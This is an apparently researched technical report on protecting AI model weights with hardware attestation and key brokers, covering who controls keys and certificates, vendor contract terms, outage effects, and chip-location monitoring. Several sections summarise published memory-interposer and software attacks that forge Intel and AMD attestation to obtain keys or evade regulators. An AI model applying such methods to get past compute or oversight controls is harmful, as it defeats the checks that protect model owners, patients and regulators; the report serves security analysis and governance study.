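
Attestation can also show the hospital which version of the model it is using. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that organisations quite often claim to run one program while others suspect them of running another. If the evidence includes hashes of the workload image and the weights, the hospital can check that it is using the version it tested and not a cheaper or newer replacement. A regulator could also publish the hash of an approved version.

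A check at start-up doesn't cover individual answers, so Bicakci's design for assessing grant applications adds a signed record for each assessment. The record contains hashes of the original document and of the cleaned-up text that the model received, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, the output and the time. An applicant who appeals could have an auditor confirm that nobody swapped the model, shortened the application or changed the score afterwards. A hospital could keep similar records for its scans, which would be useful after a missed diagnosis.

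Attestation can link a model's performance test to the model in use. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* presents two systems that do this, Laminator for small classifiers and PAL\*M for language models. The hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the model, the test data and the test result. Later, it signs another containing hashes of the model, a question and the answer. If the model's hash is the same in both, the answer came from the model that was tested.

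PAL\*M tested three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on an Intel processor with TDX and an H100. Attesting an evaluation added between 0.12% and 2.60% to the running time when the test data was in memory, and up to 10.11% when it stayed on disk. Attesting the make-up of a dataset on disk added about 68%, but this has to happen only once per dataset. Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical method, don't require trust in a chipmaker, but Asokan cites a time of about 13 minutes to prove a single language-model answer. Of the two methods, only hardware attestation is fast enough for a busy hospital to use on every scan.

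Attestation does not guarantee that an answer is correct. A model with an attested accuracy of 95% is still wrong in about one case in twenty, and the test patients may not resemble the hospital's own. Allen and colleagues note that trusted hardware can show that data came from a particular source, but not that the source was right. If a technician attaches the wrong patient's scan, the attested record will only show that the model read that scan. The hashes also can't show whether the hospital had a legal basis for using the data or whether a doctor reviewed the result.

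### The provider's case and the deployer's objection

Providers have a strong case for controlling the key. Training a leading model is very expensive, and an administrator with access to the disk could copy an unprotected model within hours. Providers also need to keep this control after delivery, because if researchers break a version of the CPU's firmware, the encryption protects very little unless the provider stops releasing keys to machines that still use that version.

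Key release can also enforce some safety terms. A developer can put a filter against dangerous requests into the workload image and release the key only to that image, so a customer who removes the filter can't decrypt the model the next time the workload starts. If the weights were unprotected, the customer could remove the filter and the developer might never find out. NVIDIA's account of the process calls attestation "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable," but this is true only of terms that software can check. A rule that a radiologist must confirm every finding, for example, would still depend on the contract.

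The deployer objects that the developer can use the same command for any reason. Whether the developer denies all requests because of a security flaw, an unpaid bill, a change of strategy or an order from its government, the hospital's server fails to start in the same way. NVIDIA's lifecycle rules require a record of who disabled key release, why, what it affected and how recovery will be approved, but they don't limit the reasons for disabling it. In effect, the developer gains a continuing veto over a system in the hospital's own building.

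How much this matters depends on what the hospital would otherwise use. If the developer offers its model only as an online service, it can already refuse the next request immediately, and the hospital has to send its data off-site. Encrypted weights on the hospital's own servers improve on that, because a refusal normally takes effect only at the next restart and the developer doesn't see the scans. If an open-weight model could do the job, encrypted weights are the worse option, because the hospital could keep a copy of the open model that starts without anyone's permission.

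A model on the hospital's premises is not necessarily under the hospital's control. NVIDIA's *Conclusion* claims that the architecture lets enterprises control the "cost and SLA of inference", where SLA means the promised level of service, but NVIDIA's own tests require that a broker outage keep the workload from starting. The hospital can therefore promise its doctors a level of service only if whoever runs the broker has promised the hospital at least as much.

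### What laboratories have proposed and deployed

Much of this design appears in OpenAI's 2024 proposal, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It called for GPUs that can prove they are authentic and for weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. Its stated concern was a break-in to the host machine or storage, so it was aimed at theft rather than at controlling customers. But a system that withholds the decryption key until attestation succeeds withholds it from customers as well as thieves.

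Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, presents a design for protecting both user data and model weights while the model runs on a cloud company's hardware. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a team that works on key management and confidential computing on GPUs. Both documents show serious interest, but neither is evidence of deployment.

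Apple, Google and Meta all run confidential inference in production, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, and its author thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building their own versions. These private clouds mainly protect users from the company that hosts the servers. The customer never receives the weights, so the developer has no key to withhold from the customer's machine.

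NVIDIA's customer page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, has the closest match to the hospital's case. It reports that Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. Deepgram, which makes voice models, does the same for regulated industries with the security company Fortanix. A vendor's customer list is good evidence that these products exist but weak evidence of how they handle keys, and it can't show whether a developer has ever refused a customer a key.

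A developer can also keep a veto without cryptography. In its security plans for OpenAI for Countries, a programme for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments, OpenAI limits access to those it has directly approved. It also reviews models before deployment, because some advanced models may be too risky to deploy in certain environments. A partner country could therefore have a powered, fully equipped data centre and still not receive the model it had planned for.

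## Who controls the keys and certificates, and what happens when they are withheld

A developer who withholds a key stops one model, but a chipmaker that withholds certificates or reference values could stop every protected model on a machine, because every developer's broker relies on the same proof. How soon the models would stop depends on how old the deployer's stored copies are and how strictly the verifier treats a missing answer.

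### Who holds what

| Holder | What it signs or serves | Legal entity and country | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | GPU certificates, firmware, reference values, certificate status | NVIDIA Corporation, United States | Revoke certificates, let them expire, publish no values for a driver, end the licence |
| Intel | CPU platform certificates, data for checking TDX quotes | Intel Corporation, United States | Revoke certificates, refuse to register a machine, stop renewing the data |
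| AMD | Chip certificates for each firmware version, revocation list | Advanced Micro Devices, Inc., United States | Revoke certificates, refuse to issue new ones, stop renewing the list |
| Cloud operator | The machine, often with stored copies of certificates | Varies | Close the account, stop supplying the copies |
| Attestation service | A signed verdict on the evidence | NVIDIA or Intel for their own services, otherwise whoever runs the verifier | Stop answering, reject the customer's access key, end the contract |
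| Key broker | The key that decrypts the model | The developer or a company both sides trust, in any country | Disable the key, change the policy, let a lease run out |

All three chipmakers are American, so a European hospital that replaced its Intel processors with AMD ones would still depend on a US company.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes attestation keys that a cloud company requests from AMD under its own identifier. The certificates for these keys lead back to AMD's root, so the company still depends on AMD.

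A chipmaker can revoke certificates at different levels. In NVIDIA's network switches, according to the company's *TPM Certificates* (2026), the certificate chain runs from a common NVIDIA root through an authority at headquarters to a separate authority for each factory. NVIDIA's GPUs probably follow a similar pattern, since their chain also includes a provisioner certificate. If so, revoking the certificate of one factory's authority would affect every GPU that factory had certified.

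AMD probably can't use its revocation list to single out one processor. Revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, and the *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (AMD, 2025) sets the serial number of every chip certificate to zero. AMD could still revoke the intermediate certificate for a whole product family. It could also target one chip by not issuing a certificate for that chip's next firmware version.

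### What NVIDIA's contracts allow

*Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing* (NVIDIA, 2026) allows free use for development but requires a paid licence for commercial use. These terms add to the main *Software License Agreement* (NVIDIA, 2026), which lets NVIDIA end the contract, with advance written notice, if it reasonably judges this necessary to comply with laws and regulations. The clause isn't limited to any particular kind of law, so an order under US export or sanctions law would probably qualify. Customers must also follow US export and sanctions rules, wherever they are.

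NVIDIA can suspend its software offerings as soon as a payment is overdue, and it can end the contract if the customer does not pay within five days of being notified. NVIDIA can also suspend them when an authorised reseller pays late, so a bank that had paid its reseller on time could still lose service.

After termination, the bank would have to stop using the software and destroy all copies. It might still have the right to use its GPUs, because the driver and the CUDA toolkit have separate terms. The bank would have to take any dispute to courts in Santa Clara County, California, although it could seek an urgent injunction elsewhere. NVIDIA's liability generally excludes lost profits and can't exceed what it received for the product over the previous 12 months.

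In the bank's licence, NVIDIA warrants that, to its knowledge, its paid software contains no time bombs or disabling code when the bank receives it. NVIDIA can still withhold a certificate or stop answering a query without using such code.

Users of the free research service have fewer rights. NVIDIA (2025) bars them from using it in production and offers no support or promised level of service. The general *NVIDIA Cloud Agreement* (NVIDIA, 2025) allows the company to suspend or end a free service at any time for any reason. It also allows the company to suspend paid cloud services before giving notice.

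NVIDIA can usually identify who is making an attestation request. An NVIDIA advisory announced that from 15 August 2025 the company would limit requests to its attestation services made without an access key, which customers obtain through an NVIDIA account. The product terms also allow NVIDIA to collect IP addresses and the certificates that identify individual GPUs. NVIDIA says it collects this information to provide the service, maintain security and troubleshoot, but the information would also be enough for it to refuse one customer while serving the rest.

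### What each refusal does

The effects below assume NVIDIA's reference architecture, in which the broker releases the key at every start after a successful check. In every row, a running job continues until something forces a new check.

| Act | Restart | New machine | Driver update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA revokes one GPU's certificate | Fails | Works | Doesn't help |
| NVIDIA revokes an authority above many GPUs | Fails on all of them | Fails if its GPUs share that authority | Doesn't help |
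| NVIDIA revokes a driver's reference values, or their certificate expires | Fails with that driver | Works with another approved driver | Solves the problem |
| NVIDIA publishes no values for a new driver | Works with the old driver | Works with the old driver | Fails at the next start |
| NVIDIA's services stop answering | Works until stored answers expire | Fails without stored answers for its GPUs | Fails without stored values |
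| Intel's services stop answering | Works until stored data expire | Fails because the machine can't register | Makes no difference |
| The broker refuses | Fails | Fails | Fails at the next start |

The end of a contract has no technical effect by itself. If NVIDIA kept answering attestation requests from a former customer's server, the server would still pass, though the customer would be breaking the agreement by using the service. If NVIDIA rejected the customer's access key, the server's requests might be rate-limited like anonymous ones or get no answer.

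NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using the current device or software and obtain a replacement if NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain. If NVIDIA has revoked the certificate for a driver or VBIOS, the user must switch to an unrevoked version. A shorter NVIDIA guide of the same name gives similar advice for expired certificates. It recommends installing a newer driver or VBIOS if the current one's certificate has expired, but replacing the device if the device's own certificate has expired.

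Replacing a revoked GPU makes sense for security. If an attacker has extracted the GPU's key, a verifier can no longer distinguish a genuine report from a forged one, and no driver update can fix that. But NVIDIA's instruction is addressed to the user, and neither guide describes a GPU that turns itself off after a revocation. The owner could presumably still use it without confidential mode, for models that don't require attestation.

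NVIDIA's remote attestation service has separate error codes for a revoked certificate, an expired certificate, an unknown status, a missing reference file and a failed connection to the OCSP service, which helps the user tell these failures apart. The claims also include a field for the reason a certificate was revoked. This is more informative than the key broker's "Access denied by policy" message. But if NVIDIA deliberately stopped answering one customer, that customer would see the same connection error as in an ordinary outage.

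Maintenance can also require new certificates. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a server must register with Intel when it first starts and again after someone adds or replaces a CPU. Some firmware security updates also require the server to register again. After one such update for several older processor lines, Intel told infrastructure providers to obtain new platform certificates and customers to refresh their stored data. A deployer that has lost contact with Intel may therefore have to choose between installing a security fix and being able to attest.

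AMD has partly solved this problem. Its chips derive a different key for each firmware version, so each version needs its own certificate, but customers can request and store certificates for versions AMD hasn't released yet. They can then update their firmware without contacting AMD for a certificate.

### How long stored data remain valid

| Item | Validity |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's answer on certificate status | 24 hours in NVIDIA's sample |
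| NVIDIA's reference-value certificates | Until October and December 2027 in Intel's sample |
| NVIDIA's GPU certificate | Until the end of 9999 in Intel's sample |
| Intel's data for checking quotes | 30 days from download |
| AMD's chip certificate | 7 years, for one firmware version |
| AMD's root and intermediate certificates | 25 years |
| AMD's revocation list | Until the next-update date in the list |
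| Intel Trust Authority's attestation result | 5 minutes in Intel's sample |

The 24-hour figure comes from a sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, which gives the time of the response and the time of the next update. The OCSP standard advises verifiers to treat a response as unreliable once the next update time has passed. A Red Hat bug report quotes the standard's wording as "SHOULD", not "MUST", so a verifier that accepts an older response goes against the advice but doesn't break an absolute rule.

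However, the 24 hours help only if the verifier accepts a stored answer. NVIDIA's verifier normally checks for the random number from its own query, which an old answer can't contain. The sample query in NVIDIA's documentation leaves the number out, so the service can also produce answers that customers can reuse.

Reference values last much longer. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* notes that NVIDIA's service sends no instructions on how long to keep them, so each client sets its own rule. In practice, they last until the certificate behind them expires or is revoked.

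The issuer's own signing certificates also expire. The certificate that NVIDIA's OCSP service used to sign the sample answer was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, so NVIDIA needed a new one to keep signing answers. In *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, a post on Intel's customer forum, jun_kimura_dc noticed that the certificate used to sign Intel's verification data was about to expire and asked when Intel would replace it. A deployer can see the expiry date in advance but can't renew the certificate.

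Intel's terms forbid production systems from fetching verification data at the moment of each check, so Intel requires operators to run a cache and publishes open-source software for one. Operators need to refresh the cached data at least every 30 days. A short outage at Intel should therefore not disrupt checks at a well-run data centre.

AMD's certificates and revocation list can also be stored locally. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, explains how to do this for servers with no internet connection. Staff fetch the chip's certificates on a connected computer, install them on the isolated server, and then load AMD's revocation list into the verifier. By default, Anjuna's verifier discards the list after 24 hours even if AMD's expiry date is much later, but an administrator can remove this limit and rely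 on AMD's date alone.

NVIDIA allows companies that sell services based on confidential computing to store its answers if they publish how often they refresh the copies and promptly tell their customers about revocations. They also may not prevent customers from going directly to NVIDIA, so a cloud company's cache can't become the only permitted source.

NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, software that stores reference values and OCSP responses on the deployer's own premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for sites with strict data sovereignty rules and for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Trust Outpost should also reduce the number of requests that very large installations send to NVIDIA. But customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

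Trust Outpost moves the copies into the deployer's building, but NVIDIA remains the only source of new ones. This could help a bank through an outage, but a bank worried that NVIDIA might permanently refuse to supply new ones would need to know how long the software accepts old OCSP responses. If the limit is 24 hours, someone at an air-gapped site has to bring in new responses every day.

### A bank loses all outside answers

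Suppose a bank has 64 GPUs in eight servers with Intel processors. It runs its own verifier and key broker, so it doesn't need a developer's permission to start its model. On 1 January 2027 (day 0), it loses contact with every outside service. The validity periods below come from Intel's and NVIDIA's documents and samples, but the download dates are assumptions.

| Required item | Last download (assumed) | Expires |
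|---|---|---|
| OCSP answers, valid for 24 hours | Just before the cut-off | Day 1 |
| Intel's verification data, valid for 30 days | 10 days before the cut-off | Day 20 |
| VBIOS reference values | Already stored | Day 289 (17 October 2027) |
| Driver reference values | Already stored | Day 341 (8 December 2027) |

The example also assumes that Intel's platform certificates for the servers are in the cache and last longer than a year. A restart needs every item, so the deadline is:

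last successful restart = earliest expiry among the required items

Here the deadline is day 1. The reference values would last most of the year, but the bank can't use them without a current OCSP response. If the verifier also requires that response to include a matching random number, the first server to restart on day 0 fails verification.

The bank can extend the deadline by changing its own rules. If it accepts old OCSP responses, it can restart servers until day 20, and if it also accepts Intel's expired data, until day 289. But it then risks trusting a GPU or processor whose maker has withdrawn approval since the cut-off. For a bank that owns the servers and has guarded them throughout, this risk may be smaller than the risk of losing the system.

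Running jobs don't stop at the deadline. Assume that each server restarts at random once every 60 days on average, because of crashes and maintenance, and that a server which restarts after day 1 is lost. The number still running on day t is then roughly:

servers still running = 8 × e^(−(t − 1)/60)

The bank would have about five servers on day 30 and three on day 60. If each server runs its own copy of the model, the service gradually gets slower. If one large model is spread across all eight servers, the first restart stops the service, on average seven and a half days after the deadline. If the bank's policy requires a new attestation every hour, all eight servers stop between 24 and 25 hours after the cut-off.

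Repairs are harder than restarts. A spare GPU has its own certificate, so it needs its own OCSP response, which the bank may not have stored. A server with a replacement CPU has to register with Intel again. It can do this through another computer, but that computer still has to reach Intel. If a processor failed on day 0, the bank would immediately lose the use of that server and its eight GPUs for protected work, even though the other servers could still restart.

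The bank would also have to postpone driver updates unless it had already stored the reference values for the new version. Its security would slowly get worse, because NVIDIA may publish fixes that the bank can't install without failing its own checks.

### When one start needs several services

Total cut-offs should be rare, but each additional outside service makes a temporary failure more likely. If a start needs several services at the same moment and they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

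total availability = A1 × A2 × A3 × …

NVIDIA's service level agreement (2025) sets a monthly availability target of 99% for its attestation services, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If a deployer also needed Intel's attestation service, a key broker and a key store, each available 99.9% of the time, all four would be available together about 98.7% of the time (0.99 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999). At those rates, the deployer would be unable to start a protected model for about 9.3 hours a month.

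If NVIDIA's three services fail independently and each is available only 99% of the time, total availability falls to about 96.7%, leaving 23.5 hours a month when the system can't start. The three services probably share equipment and often fail together, which would bring the figure closer to the first estimate.

NVIDIA's availability target excludes gaps shorter than 15 minutes, planned or unplanned maintenance, and suspensions that the contract permits. The company measures availability by whether one health-check address responds without a server error, so the service could count as available while refusing a particular customer. If NVIDIA misses the target, the customer's only remedy is extra subscription time equal to the interruption, rounded up to the nearest hour.

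These figures assume that the system requests every answer live. If it accepts stored answers, the availabilities can't simply be multiplied, because a service can be down during a restart as long as its last answer is still valid. A deployer that refreshed its OCSP answers every hour and accepted stored ones would always have at least 23 hours of validity left, enough to cover all 9.3 hours of downtime even if they came in one outage. The broker would still have to be available.

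### Which effects come from the hardware

The hardware determines whose attestation certificates can be used and when new ones are needed. On some NVIDIA equipment, a separate security chip called an external root of trust handles attestation, and NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that the chip doesn't support attestation certificates from other issuers. This is a design choice, since NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card has spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*. An AMD firmware update or an Intel CPU swap changes the underlying keys, so a new certificate is needed.

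Intel can issue an attestation result for an out-of-date machine, and the relying party decides whether to release a key to it. Intel's sample result, for example, gives a TDX machine's status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories against it. Similarly, when Intel stops servicing an old processor, it adds a notice to the verification data after the next security update, and each verifier can treat that notice as a warning or as grounds for refusal.

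Deployers can also delay a new requirement. Intel describes a grace period in which an operator downloads new verification data but doesn't load them into its cache until its machines are ready. The old data remain usable until they expire, commonly after 30 days. Anjuna's verifier refuses a server if no current revocation list is available, but an emergency setting suspends revocation checks.

Who can use these options depends on who controls key release. NVIDIA's configuration template lists expired verification data among the conditions that should cause a refusal in testing. A bank that owns its model and runs its own broker could decide on day 2 to accept the previous day's answers and restart its servers. If a developer owned the model and controlled the broker's policy, the bank would need the developer's consent to do the same.

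## What laboratory attacks show about forged attestation

A key broker that refuses faulty evidence protects a model only if nobody can forge evidence the broker would accept. Since autumn 2025, researchers have forged attestation from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing between about €50 and $1,000. These forgeries make it harder for a hospital to trust a rented server and for a developer or regulator to control an owner who keeps the server on site.

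### Attacks through the memory modules

A processor with confidential computing encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. An attacker can insert an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot on the motherboard. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks published in 2025, did this, and all three relied on the processor's encryption being deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors always produce the same encrypted form for the same data at the same address. Someone who can't decrypt the data can therefore still recognise repetitions and work out what some of them mean.

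Intel's older design for PCs didn't have this weakness but could protect much less memory. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*, Intel changed the design to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolate part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The attack recovered an attestation key using an interposer that only monitored memory traffic. The second-hand parts cost under $1,000, according to the news site SecurityWeek.

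Battering RAM, by a team including researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, redirected memory accesses so that the attacker could read and alter protected data. KU Leuven says its interposer costs less than €50. Intel and AMD had responded to an earlier attack by the same team with software fixes, but the researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can stop this one.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues, the group behind WireTap, extended the listening attack to DDR5, which current servers use. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", Intel's rating for a fully patched platform. With such a key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer. *Physical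 integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that one forged report with nonsense measurements passed.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented an active attack on DDR5 memory in *DDRop* (2026). Their interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data, which still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, they gave their own virtual machine the measurements of a trusted one, and the processor itself signed the false report.

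| Attack | Platform | Access and equipment | What it compromised | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access, under $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited physical access, under €50 | Protected memory, including Intel attestation keys | Out of scope; Intel suggests an extra integrity mode on newer processors |
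| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Physical access, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | One brief visit, $159 in parts | On TDX, protected memory and the launch measurement | Researchers told both companies before publishing |

Each attacker also needed control of the server's software, which an owner or cloud company normally has.

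After Battering RAM, Intel suggested an extra mode called cryptographic integrity. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would protect other customers' virtual machines from tampering, but that an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. An owner who wants to deceive a developer or regulator needs only to forge that measurement.

Some attacks on AMD processors don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which an EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Tom's Hardware covered Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud host alters the motherboard's firmware to read protected memory and forge reports. Fabricked falls within AMD's threat model, which treats that firmware as untrusted. AMD responded with an advisory and firmware updates in April 2026. Five months later, XCA's *Mior*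 (2026) described another software-only attack on the same part of the processor that could also forge valid reports.

### A false CPU report with a genuine GPU

None of these attacks extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU, but TEE.fail still defeated GPU attestation. The GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU answered the verifier's challenge, but the verifier relies on the CPU to show that this GPU is in the server that will receive the data and that the driver can be trusted. *C8s* (2026) proposes a design for running confidential software on Kubernetes in which "the CPU is the attestation trust anchor", even on servers with GPUs.

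Including a hash of the GPU's evidence in the CPU's report does not stop an attacker who can forge that report, because the attacker can insert the hash of evidence from a GPU in another building. Both signatures are then valid and the hashes match, so the joint verification passes.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a tool for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and passed the check while running the work without protection. In the hospital's case, the developer's broker would accept the forged result and encrypt the model's key for whoever had written the report. Putting a real confidential GPU in the same server wouldn't help much, since the forger would control the driver and could read whatever the driver can read.

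A client can also trust the wrong machine when nobody has broken the hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested connections, where the client checks a server's evidence while connecting to it. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. CENSUS's procedure for tying a GPU to a virtual machine also depends on binding evidence to a connection, so its users should check whether this attack applies.

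### Physical access at a guarded site

Intel and AMD reply that physical attacks are outside the threat model, the list of attackers a product is meant to resist. Intel (2025) notes that it published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and says it won't issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel maintains that position for DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fixes, for the same reason.

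This is a reasonable answer for a hospital that rents a server in a well-guarded data centre and worries about hackers. Someone who takes over the cloud company's software from another country can't install an interposer, and would need an accomplice at the rack to carry out the attacks in the table. Confidential computing therefore still removes a large part of the risk.

This answer is weaker if the hospital wants protection from the cloud company itself, which is one of the main reasons to buy confidential computing. The company employs both the administrators and the people with access to the racks. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by law enforcement or governments as ways to get an interposer into a server. Because access can be compelled, a hospital should consider which government can order someone to open the rack,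 as well as which can give orders to the chipmaker.

No one knows how often attackers have forged attestations outside a laboratory, and these experiments can't provide an estimate because the researchers chose their targets and had the access they needed. For TEE.fail, they tested their forgery on a non-production copy of BuilderNet, a service for the Ethereum blockchain, and on another project's test network. The prices also understate the cost of a first attack. DDRop's $159 is the cost of parts per device in a batch of ten, and excludes research and assembly labour. Later attackers will need less skill because the team has published its designs and code.

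The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers could copy a victim's memory and then restore the original data, leaving the victim no sign of tampering. A report signed with a stolen key also looks normal in the verifier's logs. Investigators would have to physically inspect servers or look for indirect signs, such as reports from one processor arriving from two places at once.

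### An owner who is the adversary

When the owner is the adversary, the attacks that vendors exclude are the ones that need to be stopped, because the owner has administrator rights and can open the server at any time without getting past a guard. Chuang and colleagues see a gap between the vendors' threat model and actual use, since many applications use this hardware specifically to avoid trusting the operator. Newer proposals have the same gap. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), which appeared nine months after TEE.fail, still recommends TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode for AI work on machines that strangers own.

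A developer who puts encrypted weights on a customer's premises depends on a protection that Intel and AMD explicitly don't offer if they accept a remote report as sufficient proof. The same is true of a regulator who asks a data centre to prove what it is running. Owners have also defeated other restrictions on chips. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes unlocking computing power and memory on a restricted NVIDIA card.

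The damage from a forged report depends on what the attestation protects. For model weights, one forgery is enough, because the machine's owner can copy the decrypted weights, and rejecting later reports won't get them back. For a continuing rule, such as a ban on certain software, the owner has to keep forging reports for as long as the violation lasts. This gives the regulator more chances to notice something wrong, send inspectors or reject the machine's certificate.

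A forged report also doesn't help when the broker withholds the key for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If the developer has closed the hospital's account, the broker won't send the key even with a perfect report. An owner who feared a cut-off would have to forge the report and copy the weights while still a customer.

A hospital or bank could hardly include such an attack in a continuity plan, since it would almost certainly break the contract and might well break the law. The attacks therefore do little to free a law-abiding deployer from outside control, though they reduce what it can safely believe about a remote machine. They are much more useful to an owner who is willing to cheat, the kind a regulator most wants to control.

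### When a repair stops compliant users

After an attack, the relying party has to decide which machines to trust again. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update, a change to the processor's built-in instructions. The affected processors include Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. If Intel revoked the certificates of all these processors, compliant customers' servers would start failing attestation along with the attackers'. Neither Intel nor AMD announced any revocation in its notices. Without revocation, compliant customers avoid an outage, but a server can have a perfect attestation status and still be open to forgery.

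If a firmware update can fix the flaw, a relying party can require the update. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another physical attack, which AMD considers out of scope but released firmware to address in December 2025. The notice gives a "Platform Info Bit" for each fix, presumably so that a verifier can tell from a machine's report whether the fix is installed. A developer who required this bit for key release would deny keys to every server without the update, including those that nobody had attacked.

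The hospital can't install this firmware on a rented server, so it has to wait for the cloud company. Suppose the developer starts requiring the fix today and the cloud company needs 20 days to install it. If the server restarts at random once every 60 days on average, the chance that it restarts too early and can't get the key is:

1 − e^(−20/60) ≈ 28%

The developer could avoid most of these failures by announcing the requirement 20 days in advance, but a forger would also have those 20 days to prepare.

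The attack on Milan processors is harder to recover from. A firmware update normally replaces an AMD chip's attestation key, but someone who has the underlying secret can probably calculate the new key. The report would then show the firmware as up to date, and the verifier could not tell that this was false. A revocation might have to cover the whole Milan family, including processors whose secrets are safe.

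Some relying parties now check where a machine is or who controls it, as well as what its report contains. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain projects that verify a server's location or accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they manage, and Intel suggests that owners identify the platform certificates they hold. An approved list makes a stolen key less useful, because a key from an unlisted processor is rejected.

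But whoever maintains the list becomes another outside authority. If they remove a server by mistake, or accept only large cloud companies, the affected deployer can't get a key even with genuine evidence. A hospital that runs its own server could vouch for that server when protecting its own patients' data, but the developer has less reason to accept the hospital's word, because the hospital itself could copy the model's weights.

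## What field use shows about checking where chips are

A regulator that approves only certain machines also needs to know that those machines haven't moved. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers send chips there through other countries. NVIDIA has a tool in use, called Fleet Intelligence, that reports where a customer's GPUs are.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

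Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. The operator installs a small open-source program, the agent, on each server. NVIDIA says the agent streams readings on power, temperature, workload and errors to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can view them on a dashboard. The agent only reads data and doesn't change the server's settings. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the agent sends health data every minute by default, updates the inventory every hour and attests the GPUs every 24 hours.

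The agent sends the GPU's signed measurements to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. This attestation works only on Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, though operators can still monitor older ones, such as the H100. NVIDIA's *DEB Installation* adds that it works only on systems that aren't in confidential mode. The hospital's GPU runs in confidential mode, so Fleet Intelligence wouldn't attest it.

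NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists the fields the service can report for each machine, including city, country, coordinates, public network address, GPU serial numbers, the attestation result and the status of the GPU's certificates. The page doesn't explain how the service determines the city. In The Standard's news report *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an NVIDIA official said the software would determine location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, and would be about as precise as other internet-based services.

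| Item in the inventory | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Compute zone, a label for a site | The operator, who sets it in the agent |
| City, country and coordinates | An estimate, apparently from response times |
| Serial numbers | The agent, which reads them from the machine |
| Attestation result | NVIDIA's service, from the GPU's signed measurements |

The operator can ask for an NVIDIA-signed copy of the inventory, which NVIDIA recommends for audits and regulatory compliance. NVIDIA states that a valid signature proves Fleet Intelligence produced the file and nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't make the contents more accurate. If an operator labels a site "Frankfurt" when the servers are elsewhere, NVIDIA will sign a report with the wrong label.

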